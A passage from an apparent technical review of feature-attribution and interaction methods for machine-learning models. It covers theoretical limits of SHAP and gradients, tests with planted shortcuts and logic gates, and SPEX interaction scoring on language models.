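The more important evidence comes from networks that Bilodeau and colleagues trained, ten on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. They then checked whether the scores predicted if raising the feature gave a higher output than lowering it, and if the output varied unusually strongly with the feature.

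SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all these tests. On the tabular data, three methods that are more local sometimes did much better: plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and a version of LIME that samples only near the input. On the images, every method performed close to random guessing.

The theorem doesn't assume that models are simple, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee it, since nobody built these networks to mislead. The image results are weaker evidence than the tabular ones because they concern single pixels, while the SHAP scores came from masking groups of pixels, and few people want to know what happens when one pixel changes slightly. Gradients succeeded on some of the tables, which suggests that those networks were fairly smooth near the test inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues also suspect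 that the models were simple.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight common methods, including LIME, integrated gradients and a standard version of SHAP, all approximate the model with a simpler function around the input. They differ in how they define "around" and how they measure the error, which helps explain the gap between methods. A method that uses only small changes to the input should be more useful for questions about such changes.

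### Querying the model directly

In the recourse experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues needed only 20 model runs per feature to find the right answer. Their SHAP calculation for the same tabular data combined 500 sampled subsets of features with 100 sampled baselines. Anyone able to compute the SHAP scores could have answered the recourse question directly with less computation.

They also prove a guarantee for the spurious-feature task. Suppose that changing the feature by one unit never changes the output by more than L. The test tries n random values of the feature in the neighbourhood and reports a dependence if any of them changes the output. It never gives a false alarm, and by their formula it detects a dependence of size ε with probability

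1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs detect the dependence 92% of the time. The impossibility theorem for the scores still holds for models within the same limit L.

The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For a watermark of ten pixels, with the same L, δ and ε, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%. Querying the model is therefore a good way to answer a precise question about a few features, but it doesn't give an overview of the model to someone who has no particular question yet. The need for such an overview is one reason people use scores.

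### When an explanation narrows down the possible models

Scores may fail on these tasks but still give the reader other information. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) tests this by examining whether an explanation reveals anything about how the model treats other inputs.

One definition of an informative explanation starts with the class of functions that the model could be, given what the reader already knows. The prediction for the input rules out some of these functions, and the explanation may rule out more. The explanation is informative if the set of functions that fit both the prediction and the explanation has a strictly smaller Rademacher complexity than the set that fit the prediction alone.

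Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can match random labels. A coin toss labels each of n randomly drawn test inputs 1 or −1. A function's agreement with these labels is the average of label times output over the n inputs. The complexity is the best agreement that any function in the class achieves, averaged over all the coin tosses and over random draws of the inputs.

For example, suppose the lender from the earlier sections has approved an applicant with a steady income and a clean credit record, and let 1 mean approval and −1 rejection. The two test inputs are an applicant with only the steady income and one with only the clean record. If the lender's rule could be any function, then for each of the four possible labellings there is a function that matches it perfectly, so the best agreement is always 1.

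Now the lender explains that a steady income guarantees approval, so the first test applicant must be approved. If the coin gives that applicant the label 1, the best agreement is still 1. If it gives −1, there is one mismatch and at most one match, so the best agreement is 0. The explanation is informative because it lowers the average from 1 to ½. If the lender also revealed the second applicant's decision, the average would fall to 0.

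Günther and colleagues require a drop in complexity because merely ruling out a few irrelevant functions is too easy. A decision tree's output is constant within each leaf, so its slope is zero at almost every input. Knowing that the slope is zero at a given input therefore rules out only the trees with a boundary exactly there, and the remaining trees can fit random labels as well as the full set can.

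How much a reader can infer from SHAP scores can depend on what they already know about the function. Eight yes-or-no functions of two yes-or-no features, a and b, output 1 for the input (1, 1). If all inputs are equally likely, each of the eight has a different pair of SHAP scores at that input, so a reader who knows the function is one of them can identify it from its scores. If the outputs can be any number, the scores no longer settle which function it is, because 0.75a + 0.75b − 0.5 has the same scores as AND.

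### Gradients and smoothness

If the model is linear, its output and gradient at one input determine it completely, so the gradient is as informative as an explanation can be. But if the model may deviate from a straight line by tiny, steep wiggles, the gradient at the input describes only a wiggle and cannot be used to infer the overall trend.

For the same reason, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, or any polynomial, with outputs between −1 and 1. We can take the function that best fits the random labels and bend it in a tiny region around the input until its gradient there matches the explanation. The test inputs almost certainly lie outside that region, so the function fits their labels as well as before.

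A limit on the slope alone doesn't prevent this bending. Günther and colleagues show that gradients become informative if there is also a limit on how fast the slope can change, because the slope then constrains the outputs nearby. The claim that gradients always succeed in a small enough neighbourhood omits this condition.

An explanation can state such a limit locally, so the reader doesn't have to know one for the whole model. It gives the slope, a radius and the maximum rate at which the slope changes within that radius. Günther and colleagues prove that such an explanation is informative for all differentiable functions with bounded slopes. The provider would have to verify that limit, which the usual methods for computing gradients don't do.

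### SHAP on deep and shallow trees

Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP scores are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth when the features vary continuously. This holds even though the scores depend on the model's outputs across much of the input space, which seems to make SHAP less vulnerable.

The SHAP scores for an input depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with that input. A randomly drawn test input almost never shares one. A deep tree can therefore have a separate leaf for each test input, with any output, and each leaf can be so small that changes to the other leaves easily offset its effect on the average.

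The proof also covers additive models built from deep trees, even though SHAP describes additive models correctly. A model with a single feature, spread evenly between 0 and 1, shows how both can be true. Suppose the output at 0.5 is 1 and the score is 0.4. By completeness, the average output is 0.6. The score is correct, but it doesn't rule out any combination of outputs at other inputs, such as 0.1 and 0.9, because a deep tree can give each of these inputs a leaf one millionth wide, with any output, and keep the average at 0.6.

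Now suppose the tree has only one split and its outputs lie between −1 and 1. The side that contains 0.5 outputs 1. To bring the average down to 0.6, the other side must cover at least a fifth of the range, starting from one end. So the tree outputs less than 1 at exactly one of the inputs 0.1 and 0.9. Without the score, we could not rule out an output of 1 at both.

Günther and colleagues prove this for any fixed limit on depth, given enough test inputs. When the number of leaves in a tree is limited, fitting the labels may take all of them. That leaves little room to adjust the tree's average output, which may conflict with the average that the scores imply.

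Dependence between features can make SHAP uninformative even for simple functions. Suppose a function's output is constant within each cell of a known grid. The scores are informative if the data reach every cell, but they can be uninformative if two features are always equal, so that all the data lie on the diagonal. SHAP with independent filling also uses outputs off the diagonal. In an example where the average output is already known to be zero, changing those outputs can produce whatever scores are needed without affecting any prediction on real data.

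More explanations of the same kind don't help with the large classes. Even with the plots that recover an additive model, the reader has to assume that the model doesn't jump between the plotted points. That assumption is usually sensible, but the scores don't establish it.

### Rules and regions

The criterion also applies to explanations without scores. Anchors, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2018, explains the classification of an input with a rule such as "income above 30,000 and age between 25 and 40". The rule's coverage is the probability that a random input satisfies it. Its precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same label as the original input.

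If the model could be a tree of any depth, a rule with 99% precision is uninformative by this criterion, because the exceptions, which make up 1% of the region, can lie anywhere in it, including at every test input. A rule with perfect precision and some coverage is informative even for these trees, because it fixes the label across a region. For trees of limited depth, imperfect rules are informative too.

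The result for the 99% rule shows how strict the criterion is. A new, randomly chosen applicant covered by the rule still has a 99% probability of getting the same label. Rademacher complexity doesn't reflect this, because it depends on which labels some remaining function could fit, not on how likely those labels are. An "uninformative" explanation is therefore one that excludes no pattern of labels, though it can still help with prediction. Average outputs, which SHAP scores do convey, are a similar case.

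Counterfactual explanations, which give an input that the model labels differently, also show why it helps to state the region an explanation covers. If the counterfactual is guaranteed to be the nearest such input, every closer input must have the original label, and the explanation is informative even for very large classes of models. In practice, programs search for a nearby input with a different label and can't guarantee that it is the nearest. Without that guarantee, the explanation is informative only for simpler classes, such as decision trees of limited depth.

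The same reasoning applies to guaranteed sufficient subsets. When features are yes-or-no, as in the lender example, a guarantee covers a non-negligible share of the inputs. But if income varies continuously, a guarantee that applies only when income is exactly 31,250 covers almost nobody, and a deep tree could satisfy it while making arbitrary predictions for everyone else. The guarantee would have to cover a range of incomes to be informative about other applicants.

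In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2025) argue that neither Shapley values nor LIME reliably detects which features matter locally, even with exact calculations and independent features. Their alternative, R-LOCO, divides the input space into regions where features have similar importance, then derives an input's scores from the region it belongs to. They report that this gives more faithful and more stable scores. To draw a firm conclusion about a particular input, a reader would still need to know how much the model can vary within that input's region.

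### What the theorems mean in practice

Both sets of results show that the scores must be combined with other knowledge, such as a limit on depth or on how fast slopes change. They do not show that the scores for a particular network are useless. It is hard to say how much of this knowledge people have about a trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments suggest that for SHAP and integrated gradients, knowing that a network came from ordinary training is often not enough.

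The positive results also have limits. Günther and colleagues count any reduction in complexity, however small, so a reader may still learn very little from an "informative" explanation. Gradients reveal everything about a function whose slope never changes, but nothing beyond the input if the slope can change arbitrarily fast. They leave open how much smoothness between these extremes a useful explanation requires. Günther and colleagues note that image classifiers with low curvature can be highly accurate, so even the smooth functions form a complex class.

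Günther and colleagues argue that an explanation inevitably depends on the model's behaviour on other inputs, because every practical method probes the model on such inputs to compute the explanation. They make this argument in reply to the objection that an explanation only has to account for a single decision and need not reveal anything about other inputs. The reply is convincing for statements such as "this feature mattered", which already compare the input with an alternative.

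They conclude that current explanations of single predictions are unsuitable for audits and high-risk uses, including under the European Union's AI Act, unless the developer asserts that the model is simple or that the explanation is locally stable. This is reasonable when an auditor can't rule out a complicated or deceptive model, but the auditor would then have to check the developer's assertion. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study a related check, in which an auditor or a group of users pools many decisions and their explanations and tests whether they are consistent. They prove upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this takes.

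## Tests on models whose logic is known

The impossibility theorems hold for whole classes of models, including many that nobody would train. Researchers also test salience methods by choosing a rule, building or training a model that follows it, and checking whether an explanation recovers the rule.

In such a test, an explanation may not match the intended rule either because the method misdescribes the model or because the model does not follow the rule. Using the rule itself as the model, as with the hand-written rules for beer reviews, eliminates the second possibility, but those rules have little in common with the networks that people want to explain. A trained network is more realistic, but it may have learned a different way to solve the task, in which case a correct explanation would look wrong.

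High accuracy is incomplete evidence that a network has learned the rule, though researchers usually rely on it. Two networks can agree on every test input and still respond differently to the partial inputs that removal methods use.

### Shortcuts planted in text classifiers

Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts, which are rules that a model picks up from its training data but that stop working when the data change slightly. They invented tokens (words or parts of words) that never occur in ordinary text, and used three kinds of shortcut:

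- Single token: "#0" means that the label is 0, and "#1" means that it is 1.
- Token in context: "#0" and "#1" decide the label only if a third invented token is also present.
- Ordered pair: "#0" and "#1" both appear, and whichever comes first decides the label.

They made training examples by inserting the tokens at random positions in real texts and setting the labels as the shortcut required. These examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted just one of the tokens into some ordinary texts and left the labels unchanged, so that the model would have to learn the combination.

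They trained BERT and an LSTM on short sentences from film reviews, on full IMDB reviews about ten times as long, and on Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. When every test text contained the shortcut, the models were at least 99.7% accurate. Models trained on the original data got 50% on these texts, the same as guessing, so nothing else in the texts predicted the label.

These checks are convincing for single tokens but weaker for the two-token shortcuts, because every text in that test set contains the full combination. A model that used only "#0", without the context token, would also get 100%. The training texts with only one of the two tokens make this less likely, but the published accuracies don't cover such texts.

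Precision is the share of planted tokens that a method ranks at the top, which means first place for a single token and the first two places for a pair. A precision of 0.5 on a pair usually means that the method found one token and missed the other. The results for the IMDB reviews, where a random ranking scores 0.01 at most, were:

| Method | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, ordered | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, ordered |
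|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Most methods found the single token in these reviews, and nearly all did worse when the label depended on two. On the other datasets, some methods missed even single tokens, and integrated gradients with BERT found them only about 70% of the time. LIME, using 3,000 random maskings per text, found the single token at least 98% of the time with both models on all three datasets.

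Gradient length was the best method for BERT, with a precision of at least 0.99 in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. This success did not carry over to the LSTM, where the method found only about half the tokens of a pair. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections, which carry a layer's input forward unchanged, make its gradients less noisy.

Small choices within a method mattered as much as the choice of method. A word has one slope for each number in its embedding, and gradient length measures the combined size of these slopes. Averaging them instead lets positive and negative slopes cancel, and precision on BERT falls to between 0.34 and 0.46. For integrated gradients on BERT, precision for a single token in the IMDB reviews ranged from 0.28 to 0.99 depending on the baseline.

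Precision can also overstate how useful a method would be in practice. LIME found 77% of the tokens in the context shortcut for BERT on the IMDB reviews, but a reader would have had to check the 97 highest-ranked tokens, on average, to find both shortcut tokens.

Even a perfect ranking of the tokens would not show which rule the model uses, as with the rating "3 out of 10". Swapping "#0" and "#1" reverses the label, but the same two tokens stay highlighted. Someone who compared many highlighted texts might still notice that order matters, because they can see the tokens in the text.

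The test also suited salience methods. Bastings and colleagues chose rules about particular words partly because highlights are well suited to showing such rules. They question whether a person could spot even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen highlights.

### Logic gates

To study how scores reflect different combinations of inputs, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024), in *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, trained networks on rules made of logic gates. In the smallest tasks, the input has eight parts, each true or false, so there are only 256 possible inputs. Two parts feed an AND gate, two an OR gate and two an exclusive-or gate, and a final gate combines the three results. The other two parts are irrelevant. Larger tasks have three parts per gate or four possible values per part. An exclusive-or gate with three parts is true when exactly one of them is.

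In a follow-up, *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) increased the number of tasks from 9 to 21 and salience methods from 12 to 14. Some of the new tasks use a single gate or only one kind of gate, which makes it easier to see which relation causes a failure. Both studies used small convolutional networks and transformers, and focused on those that classified every test input correctly.

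To define correct scores, Schwenke and Atzmueller assumed that an input with a higher score should matter more to the prediction. If either of two inputs is enough, at least one should score as relevant. No irrelevant input should outrank an input that the rule needs.

The needed inputs are those in the smallest subsets whose values guarantee the model's output. For AND, these are all the inputs when the output is true, but a single false input is enough when it is false. For a false exclusive or, they are two true inputs or, if no input is true, all the inputs. With a baseline of 0, even exact Shapley values fail this test for exclusive or at (1, 1), where both needed inputs score 0, no higher than an irrelevant input.

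In the 2025 results, integrated gradients made the fewest mistakes, but it still ranked a needed input below an irrelevant one in 26% of cases, averaged over the tasks and the two output classes. Kernel SHAP did so in 45% of cases and the worst method in 53%. These figures are favorable to each method, because Schwenke and Atzmueller tried three ways of treating negative scores and kept whichever produced the fewest such mistakes.

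No method was fully reliable on any of the logical relations, and every method had difficulty with exclusive or. Many methods also did worse when an output needed all of a gate's inputs than when one was enough. GradCAM and GradCAM++, which were designed for image networks, tended to do worse when one input was enough.

Some of these mistakes may reflect what the networks had learned. A true AND is less common than a false one, and the rarer output tended to have more mistakes even though the training data were balanced. Schwenke and Atzmueller suggest that a network might learn to recognise one class and treat the other as the default. Low scores for a default decision could then describe the network accurately.

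A network can also classify every example correctly while an irrelevant input still shifts its output slightly. A method that reports this shift describes the network correctly but fails the test. Schwenke and Atzmueller suspect that this is why SHAP made mistakes on simple tasks it should be able to handle.

Their other main finding is that the order of the scores carries hidden information. For each example, they masked every input that scored no higher than the highest-scoring irrelevant input, then trained a new network on what was left. The new networks were often more accurate than the visible inputs could justify. The average gap between their accuracy and what truth tables allowed was 22 percentage points with integrated gradients and 54 with GradCAM++. Allowing for informed guesses about the masked inputs reduced the gaps to between 4 and 21 points across the methods.

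For example, suppose a method leaves one true input visible whenever an AND is true and masks both inputs whenever it is false. One true input doesn't determine the AND's output, but the number of masked inputs reveals it. The scores then contain information about the class that someone who reads a high score as "important" would miss. In the 2024 study, this effect was most consistent when an XOR combined the gates and each input had four possible values.

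In the follow-up, Schwenke and Atzmueller also tested whether scores could act as weights. They averaged each method's scores for every input value and class, then used the averages to predict the network's output. Using pairs of values instead of single values improved average accuracy for all 14 methods. With Kernel SHAP, for example, it rose from 51% to 67%. This is weak evidence for the value of pairwise scores themselves, because most of the methods produce only one score per input. For those methods, the pairwise version reused the same scores and tracked which values occurred together.

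### One interaction value for two kinds of logic

Pairwise interaction values separate AND from OR when both functions receive the same input. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, a preprint by a single author, gives a case where the values coincide because the inputs differ. Two independent features are each equally likely to be high or low. One model is an OR, and both features are high. The other is an AND, with the first feature high and the second low. Averaging over the absent features gives:

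| | v(none) | v(1) | v(2) | v(1, 2) | Interaction | Shapley value of 1 | Shapley value of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR, both high | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| AND, second low | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.125 | −0.375 |

The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25 for OR and 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25 for AND. The first feature also has the same Shapley value in both models. It contributes 0.25 when it is added first and nothing when it is added second, for an average of 0.125.

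The first feature adds nothing when it is added after the second, but for opposite reasons under OR and AND. Under OR, the second feature has already secured the output, so the first is only a substitute for it. Under AND, the second feature has already ruled the output out, so the first has no effect until that changes. Oh calls the first feature redundant under OR and gated under AND. For example, if a loan applicant's steady income is redundant, it would still secure the top rating if their credit record went bad. If it is gated, it would start to count only once the record was clean.

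A reader with the full explanation could tell the two cases apart, because the outputs are 1 and 0 and the second feature's Shapley values have opposite signs. The example is a reason to read an interaction value together with the other features' scores.

Oh's method does this by measuring three effects for each feature:

- The standalone effect is the change when the feature alone takes its actual value.
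- The in-context effect is the change when the feature joins all the others.
- The remaining effect is the change that the other features produce without it.

In the example, the standalone effect is 0.25 and the in-context effect is 0 under both functions. When the context weakens a feature, the method labels it "redundant" if the other features make up for at least half of the lost effect, and "gated" if they don't. The remaining effect is 0.25 under OR and −0.25 under AND, so the feature is labeled "redundant" under OR and "gated" under AND.

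The other labels are "inactive", "standalone", "amplified" and "reversed". A feature is reversed if the context changes the direction of its effect. In the function 2x₁ − 3x₁x₂, with both features spread evenly between 0 and 1, raising x₁ increases the output on average, but when x₂ is 0.9, raising x₁ lowers the output.

Oh trained random forests, XGBoost models (another kind of tree ensemble) and small neural networks on functions with known mechanisms. The comparison included k-SII, an extension of Shapley values that scores each feature and each pair of features. The first feature's own value and its pair value were enough to identify almost all amplified, reversed and standalone cases, but the accuracy was 0 for redundant and gated cases.

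The score of 0 on both types is not as bad as it looks. A method that always answered "redundant" would have been right about every redundant case, so the score means that the comparison never counted an ambiguous answer as correct. It confirms that these two numbers cannot separate substitution from gating, as the example showed.

Adding the combined attribution of all the other features, and checking whether its sign matched that of the first feature's standalone effect, raised overall accuracy across the five mechanisms from about 0.50 to between 0.88 and 0.91. Accuracy was 0.89 for redundant cases and 0.73 for gated ones. Oh's own method scored between 0.86 and 0.88 overall. The same approach reached only 0.77 to 0.81 with the interaction values that SHAP computes for trees, because it missed most of the reversed cases. So Shapley-type numbers contain much of the missing information,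 but the reader has to combine several of them correctly.

### When the trained model departs from the rule

Oh ran the synthetic tests twice, once with the true function as the model and once with models trained on noisy examples of it. On the true functions, k-SII always ranked the interacting pairs above the others. On the trained models, between 94% and 95% of its top-ranked pairs were correct. Since k-SII made no ranking mistakes on the true functions, much of this drop probably comes from interactions that the trained models had added or failed to learn. For Oh's method, almost 100% of the top-ranked pairs were correct on the true functions, and between 86% and 91% on the trained models.

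Neither method reported any interactions when given an additive function, but both found small ones in a random forest trained to imitate it. Those interactions are useful for auditing the forest, but they are misleading to someone who wants to know how the data arose.

Correlated features can make a model's logic differ more from the patterns in its data. When one feature was nearly a copy of another, the trained models relied mainly on one of the two. For XGBoost, Oh's method labelled the copy inactive in 72% of cases. This label describes the model, which had largely ignored one of the features even though the two appear interchangeable in the data.

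How well the labels match the true function also depends on the cut-off below which effects are ignored. If the cut-off is 10% of the standard deviation of the output, the labels for trained models agree with those for the true functions 95% of the time. With a cut-off of 1%, the agreement falls to between 60% and 70%. The trained models reproduced the large effects well but added many small ones.

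### Equal SHAP values on real data

To see how much the labels add in practice, Oh trained random forests on data about medical insurance charges, wine quality, Californian house prices and bike rentals. Sixty test cases per dataset gave 3,360 entries, each for one feature in one case. Oh kept only the 812 whose label was not "inactive" and stayed the same in at least 80% of repetitions on resampled data. Two entries from the same dataset formed a pair if their SHAP values had the same sign and differed by at most 10%.

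Depending on the dataset, between 45% and 57% of these pairs had different labels. Among pairs with the same feature in two different cases, 36% did. For example, alcohol had SHAP values of 0.170 and 0.175 for two wines, but its effect was standalone for one wine and amplified by the context for the other.

These percentages apply to features with a clear effect, because the selection removed about three quarters of the entries. For comparison, two entries drawn at random from all 812 would have different labels about two times in three, judging by the label shares Oh reports. Entries with similar SHAP values are therefore somewhat more likely to share a label, but the relationship is weak. A classifier that Oh trained to predict the labels from the SHAP value alone was right 37% of the time, whereas always choosing the most common label would have been right 47% of the time.

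The comparison shows how often the labels separate entries that SHAP values would treat as alike. It cannot show that the labels are correct, because nobody knows the true logic of these forests. There are other ways to check individual labels. In the insurance model, smoking raised the predicted charge on its own, and a body mass index of 30 or more amplified the effect, while a lower one weakened it. Oh compared the in-context effect of smoking with the change in the prediction when smoking status was switched, and found a correlation of 0.96.

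### From planted rules to ordinary models

The planted-shortcut results support using salience to find a single token that decides the label, if someone has tested the exact method on the same kind of network. They give less support for using it to find combinations of tokens. Gradient length found both tokens of a pair in BERT, but other methods often missed one, and no ranking showed how the two tokens worked together.

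Real shortcuts are probably harder to find than planted ones. An invented token that always predicts the label stands out from the rest of the text, whereas a real shortcut may be an ordinary word that predicts the label only sometimes and competes with other evidence. Success on planted tokens is therefore closer to a minimum requirement for a method than to an estimate of how well it will find real shortcuts.

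Failures on simple rules generalize somewhat better to larger models. Schwenke and Atzmueller argue that AND, OR and exclusive or will also occur as parts of more complex tasks, so there is little reason to trust a method on a large network if it mishandles them in a small one. Still, a network trained on a few hundred combinations of inputs may represent a rule quite differently from one trained on millions of texts.

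The trouble with exclusive or matters more if such relations are common. Schwenke and Atzmueller think they are rare in images and text, where a class usually consists of certain patterns that can appear in many places, and one pattern seldom excludes another. They argue for this but don't measure it. Negation is a counterexample in text, since the two negative words in "never fails to impress" cancel, much as two true inputs make an exclusive or false.

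*Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) applies the design to large language models. It uses only synthetic data to test attribution methods when the models learn a task from examples in the prompt.

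## Interactions and intermediate steps in language models

Tests with planted rules show that salience scores can miss a combination of tokens, but these tests do not measure how much ordinary language models depend on combinations. More recent methods measure that dependence by scoring interactions among hundreds of words. Interaction scores still describe only how the output depends on the input, so researchers have to look inside the network to find the intermediate steps.

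### Scores for groups of features

Every group of features can have an interaction of its own, but a text contains far too many groups to list. An interaction index therefore gives scores only to groups up to a chosen size, known as its order. It then has to share out the effects of larger groups, and the main indices do this differently:

- Shapley–Taylor gives groups below the chosen order only their own effects. It divides each larger group's effect equally among the groups of exactly that order inside it.
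- Faith-Shap chooses the scores whose sums come closest to the value function. It matches the outputs for the empty and full inputs exactly, and gives most weight to subsets with very few or nearly all of the features.
- k-SII averages the interaction of each group of the chosen order over the other features that may be present, much as a Shapley value does for one feature. It then corrects the scores of smaller groups so that the total is right. At order 2, it gives the SHAP interaction values.

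Take the product abcd with all four features at 1 and a baseline of 0. The whole effect of 1 is a four-way interaction, but an index of order 2 has to express it through single features and pairs:

| Index | Each feature | Each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1/6 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/5 | 3/10 |
| k-SII | −1/4 | 1/3 |

With four features and six pairs, each row adds up to 1. But someone who added the scores for only three of the features would expect an output of 0.5, 0.3 or 0.25, when the function outputs 0.

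A higher order would solve this, but the number of groups of d words in a text of n words grows roughly as n^d, so doubling the length of the text multiplies the number of groups by about 2^d. A text of 100 words has 161,700 groups of three and about 75 million groups of five. Methods that list every group therefore tend to stop at around 20 features.

Gradient methods also have higher-order versions. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) develops a general theory of them from integrated gradients and checks it on a few examples.

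### How SPEX searches for interactions

Kang and colleagues designed SPEX to find interactions in texts of up to about 1,000 words without listing every group. It relies on sparsity, the assumption that only a few of the possible interactions matter. It writes the value function as a Fourier transform, which gives every group T of features one coefficient F(T):

v(S) = Σ F(T) × (−1)^(number of features that S and T share)

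A group's coefficient is added if S contains an even number of its features and subtracted if S contains an odd number. For AND, the coefficients are ¼ for the empty group, −¼ for each feature and ¼ for the pair. Exclusive or, which salience methods handled so poorly, is simpler than AND in this form because it needs only two coefficients, ½ for the empty group and −½ for the pair.

SPEX finds the large coefficients as follows:

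1. It sets up eight on–off switches and connects each word to a random selection of them. A word stays in the text if an odd number of its switches are on, and otherwise a placeholder replaces it. The 256 settings of the switches produce 256 masked texts.
2. It runs the model on these texts and transforms the outputs into 256 totals. Each group's coefficient goes into exactly one total, so if few coefficients are large, most totals contain at most one of them.
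3. To find out which group a large coefficient belongs to, it repeats the runs with certain words flipped from kept to masked or the reverse. The coefficient changes sign if the flipped words include an odd number of the group's words. Flipping "never" alone, for example, changes the sign for the pair "never" and "fails", but flipping both words doesn't. The pattern of signs over many flips identifies the group.
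4. It does all this with three different sets of connections. Once it has found a coefficient, it subtracts it from the totals in all three sets, which may leave another large coefficient on its own. It stops when it can't identify any more.

Small coefficients in the same total can make some of the signs in step 3 wrong. SPEX therefore chooses the flips according to an error-correcting code, the kind used to reconstruct messages sent over a noisy line. With the standard settings, it can identify groups of up to five words.

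The coefficients it finds form a surrogate function, a short formula that predicts the model's output for any masked version of the text. Simple formulas convert these coefficients into Shapley values or any of the indices above.

With the standard settings, a text of about 100 words requires 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 runs of the model, because step 3 uses 41 versions of each masked text. A text of 1,000 words requires 43,008 runs, only about a third more.

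### How much interactions matter

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. The first used 160 film reviews and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The other two, HotpotQA and DROP, used Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, while DROP questions may require counting or adding up facts in a paragraph. The features were sentences in HotpotQA and words in DROP. For the reviews, the value function was the model's raw score for "positive". For the questions, it measured how likely the model was to produce its original answer from the masked text.

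They then compared each method's predictions with the model's outputs on 10,000 random masks per text. The measure, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average output. The table shows some of the results. "Best additive" is the better of LIME and Banzhaf values, which resemble Shapley values but weight all subsets equally.

| Task | Length | SPEX | Best additive | SHAP |
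|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews | 64–127 words | 0.87 | 0.66 | −1.17 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP | 128–255 words | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| DROP | 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | −5.29 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

The effect of interactions can be measured most clearly on the shortest inputs. These have few possible masks, and the runs covered a large part of them, so nearly all the variation in the output that the best additive formula missed must come from interactions. That share is about 16% for film reviews and 62% for HotpotQA. For the short HotpotQA inputs, even the best possible set of scores, one per sentence, would describe less than half of how this model's answers depended on the text.

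Kang and colleagues summarise the gain on long inputs as up to 20%. For inputs with at least 64 features, SPEX's R² is 0.04 to 0.24 higher than that of the best additive method. SPEX still leaves much of the variation in long texts unexplained, about half for some DROP paragraphs.

SHAP's negative values look worse than they are, because Shapley values must add up to the output for the full text but are not defined to predict outputs for random subsets. The additive column is therefore the fairer comparison.

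SPEX was not clearly better than the older indices when listing all the groups was still feasible. On HotpotQA texts of 16 to 31 sentences, it had an R² of 0.67, while Faith-Banzhaf, a version of Faith-Shap that weights all subsets equally, reached 0.72 at order 3. The advantage of SPEX is that it still works on longer texts. Its formulas can also be short, with about 82 coefficients on average for reviews of more than 1,000 words.

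All these figures describe behavior on masked text. A random mask removes half the words on average, and people rarely give a model such text. Sarpong and Commey argue that any attribution has meaning only relative to its value function, reference input and perturbation method. An R² of 0.87 measures accuracy on randomly masked reviews, and it could be much higher or lower for the changes a reader has in mind, such as replacing one word with another.

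HotpotQA's annotators marked the sentences a person needs to answer each question, so explanations can also be checked against human judgment. Kang and colleagues took the ten strongest interactions in each text and calculated what share of their sentences the annotators had marked. The share was higher for SPEX than for Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf of order 3, however many runs the methods used. In one text of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. These results are encouraging, but they don't prove that the explanations are correct, because a model can answer a question without using the evidence a person would need.

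### The trolley problem and the dog with a ball

In the usual trolley problem, pulling a lever would divert a runaway trolley that is heading towards five people. Kang and colleagues changed the puzzle so that the trolley is heading away from the people, and added that pulling the lever might cause physical strain because "you haven't yet stretched". They then asked models whether it is true that you should not pull the lever. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time.

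According to SHAP, the two occurrences of "trolley" contributed most to the wrong answer. SPEX found a negative four-way interaction between both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Since these words are typical of the original puzzle, Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be overfitted to it. That is a reasonable guess, and it would have been harder to make from the separate SHAP scores. However, the interaction only shows that the four words together push the answer towards "false", and the explanation for this comes from people who know the puzzle.

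Llama 3.2 3B was right only 11.8% of the time, apparently for different reasons. SHAP gave the most negative scores to words such as "pulling" and "lever", and positive scores to the words around them. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the sentence about stretching. When Kang and colleagues deleted that sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8%, even though it should have made the right answer easier to find.

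Deleting the sentence supports the SPEX result for Llama, but the model still failed about four times in five without it, so the sentence was not the main cause of the failures. Much of the disagreement with SHAP concerned single words, whose scores change once the interactions are listed separately.

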